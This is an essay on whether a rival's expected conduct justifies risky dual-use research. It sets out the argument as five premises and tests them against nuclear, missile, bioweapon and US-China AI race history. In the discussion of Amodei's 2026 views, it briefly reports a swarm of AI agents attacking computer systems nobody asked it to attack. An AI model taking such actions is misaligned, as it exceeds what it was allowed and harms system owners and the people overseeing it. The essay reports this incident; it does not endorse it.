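# Whether competitive pressure justifies proceeding with risky dual-use technology

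## The argument from competition and the terms it uses

The argument from competition is the claim that a rival's expected conduct justifies research that would otherwise be too risky. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb relied on it in 1949 and 1950. People now use it to defend work on dangerous pathogens, the enhancement of soldiers, and safety policies in which an AI company's duties depend on what its competitors do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a short version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote. He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

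Those two sentences are predictions about other people. Concluding from them that one is permitted to proceed takes several more steps, which people who make the argument often leave out.

### The terms

"Dual-use" has a narrow legal sense and a broader, looser one. In European Union export law, dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples from biology, such as recombinant DNA in the 1970s and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. It notes that the broadest sense in use covers any technology with good or bad purposes, which would include a kitchen knife. The paper suggests limiting the term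 to technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

The word "negligent" matters because the civil-military test does not cover accidents. A laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine may have no military purpose, but the virus can still escape. The World Health Organization's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* likewise includes inadvertent harm alongside malicious misuse. For bombs, viruses and software alike, dual-use technology can be defined as technology or knowledge that can serve beneficial ends and also cause serious harm, by misuse or by accident.

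Competitive pressure is the effect of a rival's likely gains on an actor's choices. It leads a company or government to do things it would not do without rivals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out systems for strategic or economic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe ones. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest mean severity, 3.49 on a five-point scale. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6%, where "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths. The panel evidently considers the pressure itself a hazard, though these figures are averages of opinion and not measured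 frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues stress.

A race is a narrower kind of contest, in which each side speeds up, and may give up safety, mainly to get ahead of the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the same test of motive to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task. It says an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, are driven primarily by the wish to reach AGI before others. A company that hurries because patients are waiting for a drug is not racing, however fast it goes. A racer has two standing priorities, which are to avoid any rule that would slow its own work and to slow its competitors where it can. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), racing leaves actors less able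 to exercise caution, do the necessary safety research or notice signs of danger.

Unilateral restraint means holding back whether or not rivals do the same, while mutual restraint means holding back on condition that rivals do too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out how someone who believes in racing ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst: racing while the rival holds back, neither racing, both racing, and holding back alone. Anyone with that ranking will think it foolish to hold back alone, but will still prefer both sides holding back to both racing. We can therefore learn very little about mutual restraint from evidence that unilateral restraint puts an actor at a disadvantage.

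Practical proposals often combine unilateral and coordinated measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Anthropic unilaterally committed to one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the rate of progress await coordination with other companies and governments.

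### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, with "we" standing for whoever is making the argument, it runs as follows.

1. A rival will proceed whatever we do.
2. It is worse if the rival gets there first or alone.
3. Our proceeding improves the outcome by more than the risk it adds.
4. No available form of restraint would do better.
5. Nothing else forbids the act.

Therefore we may, or must, proceed.

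In everyday use, people usually state only premise 1. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), a paper on research ethics, gives the popular wording as "if we do not do research on X or develop X, someone else will", and criticizes its use to dismiss ethical concerns of every sort. This premise alone does not justify doing either, just as knowing that a burglar is going to rob a house does not entitle the neighbour to rob it first.

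Premise 1 also combines two claims, that the rival intends to proceed and that nothing we do could change this. The second, expressed by the words "whatever we do", is the stronger claim. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which imagines companies competing to build digital emulations of human brains, describes such reasoning as having a "perversely self-fulfilling character", because companies that all act on the fear of competition create the competition they feared. The paper does not call this a refutation, and rightly, since a rival may have its own reasons to proceed. But anyone who relies on premise 1 has to show that the rival would proceed whatever we do, not just that it is working on the technology now.

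Premise 2 is true only if the parties differ in some relevant way. In a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Others appeal to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Being first is also different from being the only one to have a technology. A rival who gets it three months before everyone else may gain rather little, while a rival who remains the sole owner of a powerful weapon may gain a great deal.

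Premise 3 compares the benefit of joining in with the added risk, and it can be false even when both earlier premises are true. In an invented example, a country that joins in lowers the chance that its rival gets there first from 60% to 40%, and the rival getting there first would cause 10 units of harm. The benefit is 0.2 × 10, or 2 units. If joining in also adds a 3% chance of a disaster causing 100 units of harm, the added risk is 3 units, and the country has made things worse. Any extra danger from the rival speeding up in response is easy to forget, but it also counts as added risk.

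The alternatives in premise 4 include stopping, a slower programme, purely defensive research, export controls and an agreement with the rival. People sometimes infer premise 4 directly from premise 1, because no agreement is possible if the rival cannot be swayed. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, objects to this inference in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), describing people who give up on coordination because they presume, without checking, that the other players are committed to winning.

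Premise 5 allows for moral limits that apply even when the benefits outweigh the harms. For example, a state that develops a weapon after promising by treaty not to breaks its promise, whatever the benefits. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* observes that in other areas of life we set extremely high bars for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others. It is not obvious why rivalry should lower those bars.

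Even if all five premises are granted, they support the claim that an actor may proceed more strongly than the claim that it must. A government can cite its duty to defend its citizens as a reason it must proceed, but it is harder to see what would oblige a private company to enter a dangerous field.

The premises also help to identify where people disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it confers a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or likely to race. These assumptions expand on premises 1 and 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four for much of their paper and still reject racing, because they think it adds too much danger and cooperation is a better option. Those are objections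 to premises 3 and 4, so a defender of racing can't answer them with more evidence about China's intentions.

### Explanation, excuse and justification

"We had to, the others were doing it" may be an explanation, an excuse or a justification. An explanation gives the cause of someone's conduct and leaves open whether it was right. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but asks for less blame, while someone who offers a justification denies that it was wrong.

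There is fairly good evidence that competition explains risky conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a stylised contest in which unsafe development offered speed and a chance to catch up. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result is not surprising. Competition can also explain the conduct of people who never use it to justify their actions to themselves. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a case study of AI firms under competitive pressure, draws on the idea of ethical fading, in which people in an organisation stop noticing moral considerations. They do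 not weigh a rival's conduct against a danger, because they no longer see the danger as a moral question.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk as saying that AI companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor who races will crush one who does not. This resembles the excuse of duress in criminal law, but it fits the legal standard poorly. Courts in England and the United States generally accept duress only where the defendant faced a threat of death or serious injury, and they tend to refuse it to people who knowingly put themselves in the situation. Losing a market is a real harm, but it is not death or serious injury, and the companies chose to enter the market.

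Excuses and justifications also differ in practice. An excuse applies to something already done, so it is of little help to someone still deciding what to do. It also gives others no reason not to intervene. A regulator who thinks a laboratory's haste is excusable can still forbid it, but has much less reason to if the haste seems justified.

Grace shows how quickly people go from explaining behavior as a race to justifying it as one. She compares AI development to an event where chess champions play furiously although all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but doing so is a bad mistake. Grace argues that, likewise, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not establish that going fast is in their interest. Yet people use "it's a race" to justify serious harm to others, which requires that the incentives really be those of a race, not just that others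 are moving fast.

### Whose good, and which rival

If going fast is best for the party that does it, that party has a self-interested justification, which the rest of the world may have no reason to accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this kind of justification from a moral one. They attack the view that racing serves a nation's own interest, and point out that a moral case for racing must also show that the nation's victory would be much better for the world, which is a far more demanding claim.

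Public statements seldom distinguish a competitor's own advantage from a benefit to the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which concerns the winner and not the rest of the world. Musk's remark applies the same thinking to a firm. Anthropic's case for democratic leadership appeals to more than one nation's advantage, as does the worry Grace described in Time in 2023 that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. Grace also noted that "we" in such statements can mean researchers in the West or the staff of one company, and a reason that holds for the West need not hold for the company.

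A government can bind every firm in its territory at once, so a company that says "our domestic competitors would carry on" is giving a reason for regulation. Amodei accepts this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he proposes a common legal framework for the race between companies within democracies. No comparable authority governs states. An argument from competition against domestic rules therefore has to be about foreign countries.

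Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made that claim in September 2026. He told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Together with Amodei's statement that a single company's abstention changes little, this leaves nobody to make the decision, because the executive points to other companies and countries while the legislator hands the question back to the companies.

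### What "proceed" covers

"Going ahead" with a risky technology could refer to several different decisions. Suppose an AI company has found a promising way for its models to design their own successors, and learns that a foreign competitor is working on the same idea. The company has to decide whether to study the method at all, whether to double the team to finish in half the time, whether to skip the outside safety tests, whether to publish, and whether to put the result into a product.

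A competitor's existence affects each decision differently. It may be a good reason to study the method, since a country that understands a danger can prepare for it. It is a weaker reason to hurry, and how weak depends on how close the competitor is and how much a few months matter. Skipping the tests requires separate evidence that the time they take would lose the lead. Competition tends to be a reason against publishing, because publishing gives the competitor the method. A company that wants only to understand the method or avoid surprise can keep the result internal and sell nothing.

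*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models laboratories that discover a hazard and must choose whether to announce it. A verifiable warning helps defenders, but it also reveals some of the laboratory's progress to competitors, which may lead them to speed up. In the model, laboratories with valuable leads therefore withhold true findings more often. Larger rewards for public warnings produce more warnings, but also more pursuit by competitors per warning. A confidential channel with the same reward reduces that pursuit. Real laboratories have motives that the model leaves out, but the result shows that "publish or stay silent" is too coarse a choice.

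Amodei's position during 2026 depends on distinguishing two senses of "proceed", because competition can be a reason to keep building AI without being a sufficient reason to build it at full speed. In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed for a slight moderation at most. By September Amodei was saying that companies must slow the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and frames the issue as one of how to build AI as well as whether to. Amodei's view of rivals had stayed much the same, but on Amodei's account speed had become more dangerous, because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer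 systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

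## Whether a rival will proceed whatever we do

Premise 1 is a forecast of what a rival will do, including what it would do if we held back. Governments have to make that forecast while the rival hides its plans, and they usually cannot check it until decades later, when archives open and participants write memoirs. We now have such records for several weapons programmes of the last century, so we can compare what one side believed with what the other was doing, and make a reasonable guess at what restraint would have changed.

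### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was well founded when it began. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany started a formal uranium research programme the following April and banned uranium exports, according to the Department of Energy's history *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. That month, the chemist Paul Harteck told the German War Office that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage". As late as October 1940, Werner Heisenberg's reactor experiments were comparable to those of Enrico Fermi in New York.

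American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as able as American ones and had reached the same conclusions. The warning also helped his case for a faster American programme.

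German physicists understood the possibilities, but at about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would cost more than they could afford and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. An error by the physicist Walter Bothe in 1941 had already led them to rule out graphite for their reactors, leaving only expensive heavy water. When Germany surrendered, they had still not achieved a chain reaction like the one Fermi produced in December 1942. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German scientists in British custody believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

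The Americans were slow to accept that there was no German bomb. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while some reports, such as those of German uranium stocks, remained unexplained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. In November the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear work, found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the programme had never got beyond research and development. Groves still seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring. He wanted every contrary sign explained, which is rarely possible before a rival surrenders.

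Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. According to an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he stayed on unhappily for some months because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

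No other scientist at Los Alamos did the same, although many had joined for the same reason. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they continued, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in Rotblat's view, were content to let other people decide what to do with their work. None of these reasons depended on a German bomb. A project that starts because of competition can continue after that reason no longer applies.

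American restraint in 1942 would probably have changed nothing in Germany, because the Germans had decided to hold back from building a bomb due to its cost, and they knew little about the American effort. Nobody in Washington could have known that, and even a modest chance of Hitler alone having the bomb was a serious reason to proceed. That reason was much weaker by 1944. Wellerstein traces how the project's purpose shifted over this period from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, which had no bomb and no prospect of one.

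### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. In response, several physicists and officials called for a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission explosion to ignite a far larger fusion explosion. Edward Teller, the leading advocate among them, had long held a version of premise 1. In a 1945 letter to Fermi, he argued that if the weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it, only delay it (discussed in Galison and Bernstein, 1989).

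When the Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb, its General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop it in a report dated 30 October 1949. The members objected that the bomb's explosive power had no upper limit and that using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. They opposed the effort even though they thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

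They disagreed about how far American restraint should depend on other nations. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally never to build the bomb. They accepted that "the Russians may succeed", but replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack about as well as a Super could. They also hoped that an American refusal would set an example. Fermi and I. I. Rabi, in a minority annex, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. If another power broke the pledge, they thought, instruments outside its territory would very probably detect its tests.

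President Truman rejected both in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books. By his account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded Truman that a unilateral American refusal would not stop others from developing the weapon, and that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and when everyone nodded, he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

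Truman asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, not whether they would or whether anything the United States did might affect that. Later evidence suggests that he would have been right to expect them to try. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation, and nothing Oppenheimer or his ally James Conant said gave him a solid reason to expect Moscow to follow an American example. Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could.

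Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence about Soviet intentions, but it is not evidence of how much the United States would have lost by waiting. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, addressed that question in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and that the Americans would have started a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. That test involved some fusion, but its yield of about 400 kilotons was less than that of the largest American fission bomb, and its design could not reach the megaton range. York compared the dates on which each side would have tested a true "superbomb", meaning one of the Super type with a yield of at least a megaton.

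| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's "most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's "worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have ended up roughly even. York argued that a few months either way would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes years and the United States had more production capacity. It also had far more ordinary atomic bombs. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 American weapons and 200 Soviet ones.

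York thought a Soviet delay was more likely because the American test of 1952 had helped the Soviets. It showed them that a much better design existed. Its fallout may also have contained clues to how the design worked, a possibility that Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews explored in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990). Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled the fallout analysis, so they may have learned nothing from it. But they did not need the analysis to know that the device had worked, because the whole world could see that.

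York's dates are less certain than they look in the table. He assumed that American designers would have found the crucial idea about as fast in 1954 as they did in 1951. Wellerstein doubts that we can know this, since Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it while working hard on the problem. Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have politically survived a unilateral refusal followed by a Soviet breakthrough. He complained that Truman saw only two options. A third option, roughly what Fermi and Rabi had in mind, was a ban on thermonuclear tests. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it. No official developed the idea or put it to Truman.

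We don't know whether Stalin would have accepted such a ban. Sakharov's remarks make it seem unlikely, but they concern an American decision to stop, and Stalin might have responded differently to a conditional offer. Given York's dates, making the offer would have carried little risk. So premise 1 was probably true of the hydrogen bomb in the sense that the Soviets were going to try to build it, but how soon they succeeded probably depended on what the Americans did.

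### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could field 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 by 1962 at the latest. The United States had none in service at the time. Politicians and journalists called the expected shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

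The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, US intelligence lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, because the Soviets had only about four launchers in service for their first intercontinental missile. The United States by then had several dozen intercontinental missiles, as well as missiles on submarines.

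The analysts had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could produce, then assumed the factories would produce it. Truman had made the same inference in 1950, but this time it led to the wrong answer. The Soviets' first missile was too cumbersome to be worth deploying in large numbers, so they waited for better ones. Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that the Soviets were turning out missiles like sausages. A weak rival has a motive to look strong, so its claims are poor evidence that it is ahead.

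In September 1967, when the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said in a speech that it would have built a smaller force with better information. In 1961 there had been no evidence that the Soviets planned to use their full capacity to build missiles, he said, but planners had insured against it anyway. He also thought that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. If the Kennedy administration had built only what the true figures called for, the Soviets would certainly still have built some missiles, and their humiliation over Cuba in 1962 gave them another reason to. We can only guess how many fewer they would have built.

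### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. The United States then destroyed its stockpile. Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign.

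The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons using plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a leak, but they did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

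Soviet conduct on biological weapons is the most damaging case for anyone who believes that rivals will follow a good example. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe the Soviet record on arms treaties generally as extremely poor, which is hard to dispute for biological weapons. The Americans stopped and the Soviets took advantage, much as Sakharov said they would have done with the hydrogen bomb.

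Still, this does not mean that the United States should have continued its programme. The Soviet programme was decades old by 1969, and nothing suggests that an American one would have ended it. American nuclear weapons also deterred a biological attack. Continuing would have kept open a second set of laboratories from which something could escape, and it would have given Soviet officials a better excuse for their own programme. Some of them apparently believed that they already had one. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, hoping to make the Soviets waste money. If Garthoff is right, the Soviets were partly responding to a nonexistent programme that American intelligence had helped convince them was real.

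### Imagining a race and missing one

A government can believe it is in a race when it isn't, as the Americans did over missiles and, by 1944, over the German bomb. It then takes unnecessary risks and may spend a fortune on them. A government can also miss a real race, as Western governments largely did with Soviet biological weapons, and may later find that a hostile power has a weapon it cannot defend against.

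Officials usually, and understandably, fear missing a real race more than preparing for one that isn't happening, partly because missing a threat is much more likely to end their careers than overbuilding is. It is also very hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist. And the people who supply the warnings often have something to gain from them, as did Compton in 1942 and the US Air Force, whose estimates of Soviet missiles were consistently among the highest. We should therefore expect more false alarms than a neutral observer would raise, though any particular warning may still be true.

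Acting on a false alarm wastes money, and it can also make the alarm come true. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, a term that John Herz introduced in 1950. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, define it as a situation in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. Suppose that country A wrongly believes that country B is building a weapon, and starts building one to be safe. B can see A's laboratories and budgets but not its motives, so B starts too. A's spies then report that B has a programme, and A concludes that it was right all along. A might have discovered its mistake if it had waited, but by acting it removed the evidence that would have corrected it.

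One side's research can also help the other more directly, through espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, attended the secret American conference on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946 and later confessed to passing nuclear secrets to the Soviets. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky on finding about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the safes of Soviet intelligence. A country that speeds up its research to stay ahead of a rival with good spies is also advancing the rival's research. York came to think that American policy had driven the whole contest "at a substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for American security, as he wrote in the preface to his book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011).

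The security dilemma does not explain every arms race. Stalin wanted the hydrogen bomb for reasons that a friendlier American posture would not have removed. To tell the cases apart, it helps to look at what the rival was doing before we acted and whether it was making the commitments a crash programme requires. Germany had uranium and brilliant physicists but no plants on the scale of the American ones in Tennessee and Washington State, and the Soviet Union of 1960 had factories but hardly any launchers. Large, expensive commitments were a much better guide to whether a rival would proceed than talent or industrial capacity.

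### Is China racing to build AGI?

The American government has largely decided that it is in a race to develop AI. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the statement that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Arbel and Tokson also quote Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", the danger that AI systems will not do what people want.

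"China is racing" can mean that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, that the Chinese state has made it a priority to build it before the United States does, or that China would continue at the same speed if the United States slowed down. Premise 1 depends on the third claim, but most of the available evidence concerns the first two.

There is little doubt that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the firm's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Statements like these, which American companies also make, help attract staff and investors, but they are probably more than advertising, because both firms train models close to the frontier.

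There is much less evidence about the Chinese state's intentions. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, reviewed the question in 2025 and found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it seeks AI that would let it dominate everyone else. AI appeared to be one major priority among many, and the party appeared to be interested mostly in particular applications. The journalist Garrison Lovely had pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence for its claims about Beijing's intentions. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a large AI plan in August 2025, but its main targets are for how widely the economy uses AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030.

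Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the fullest case that China has a different goal. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, argues that China is putting "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and phones while American companies pursue AGI. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. Its AI companies compete mostly with each other for customers, and neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. China spends a fraction of what America does on AI infrastructure. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold.

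The chips are the strongest evidence on the list, because a government in a desperate hurry would be unlikely to obstruct its own laboratories. But Beijing may be giving up some speed now to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off, as a country might if it expected a long contest. Graylin's evidence counts against a Chinese sprint, but it is compatible with a patient attempt to overtake the United States. Graylin also grants that the state can redirect these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

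The narrowing gap between the two countries' models is harder to interpret. Graylin estimates that it had shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months by the spring of 2026. Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution thinks that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, gave the United States at least six months with a capability that China lacked (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, June 2026). Whichever estimate is more accurate, Chinese companies have kept close to the frontier with far less computing power. But their capability doesn't establish their intentions, and the missile gap shows the risk of inferring one from the other.

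Part of the explanation is that AI methods spread to competitors. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The hydrogen bomb test of 1952 had a similar effect, if York is right. Chinese companies have also used distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has reported campaigns by three of them that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, spread slowly because they depend on factories and craft knowledge. For AI methods, however, rapid American development probably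 speeds up Chinese development.

Dodge and Hochberg have a darker view of Beijing, which leads them to the opposite policy. They expect China to sign an AI agreement, break it, and rely on American courts and companies to keep it. They cite China's record on trade agreements and point out that the side that is behind gains most from slowing everyone down. They also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets in 2025. The spying shows a willingness to exploit American AI, but it is little evidence of a wish to build AGI first. China's trade record is better evidence of whether it would keep a promise. Together with the history of Soviet germ weapons, it makes a strong case against trusting a signature alone, though it doesn't settle what inspectors might be able to check.

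But Dodge and Hochberg do not really believe that China will proceed whatever the United States does. They want strict controls on chips, cloud computing and chipmaking tools, and they cite estimates that these chokepoints could hold for five to ten years. (They note that Claude largely wrote the section containing these estimates.) If the estimates are even roughly right, the United States has a good deal of influence over how fast China moves. One can't treat Chinese progress as fixed when arguing against American restraint and as adjustable when arguing for export controls.

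Ferguson firmly believes the race is real but does not want to speed it up. He sees "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between the superpowers. He regards Beijing's fear as rational, because the United States is likely to reach AGI first and says openly that it wants dominance. This security dilemma is dangerous because fear might lead China to move against Taiwan, where factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, before China's position gets worse. Ferguson proposes an arms control agreement and, unlike Dodge and Hochberg, thinks that being behind gives China a sincere reason to want one. The Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, but they did not face the same risk of a crippling first strike from software.

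On this evidence, China is unlikely to give up advanced AI because the United States sets an example. Its companies want to build it, and its government wants the economic and military benefits even if it has no plan to reach AGI first. There is very little evidence for the stronger claim that China would go just as fast if American companies slowed down. Those companies produce much of the work that China learns from, and American alarm could help turn China's commercial effort into a national crash programme. Such a programme would be difficult to hide completely, because Beijing would probably stop restricting purchases of foreign chips, merge or direct its competing laboratories, and build data centres on something like the American scale. If it began to do those things while the United States was holding back, sceptics of the stronger claim would have to change their minds.

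## What follows if someone else would do it anyway

Forecasts about rivals are often wrong, but suppose one is right and someone else probably would step in. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a given actor did not. A scientist who joins a weapons laboratory may say that refusing would make no difference, because an equally able colleague would take the job, or that it would make things worse, because the next candidate is more dangerous. If refusing would make no difference, one objection to the job disappears, but the scientist still needs a reason to take it. Keeping a more dangerous candidate out of the job would be such a reason.

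### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In the story, as retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work, partly because of poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job would probably go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

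A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on total welfare, will tell George to take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and traced it to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. Under that doctrine, George would be responsible for the work a more zealous chemist did in his place. Williams also objected on grounds of integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he lives by, and the utilitarian asks him to drop it as soon as other people's plans mean that keeping it would reduce total welfare.

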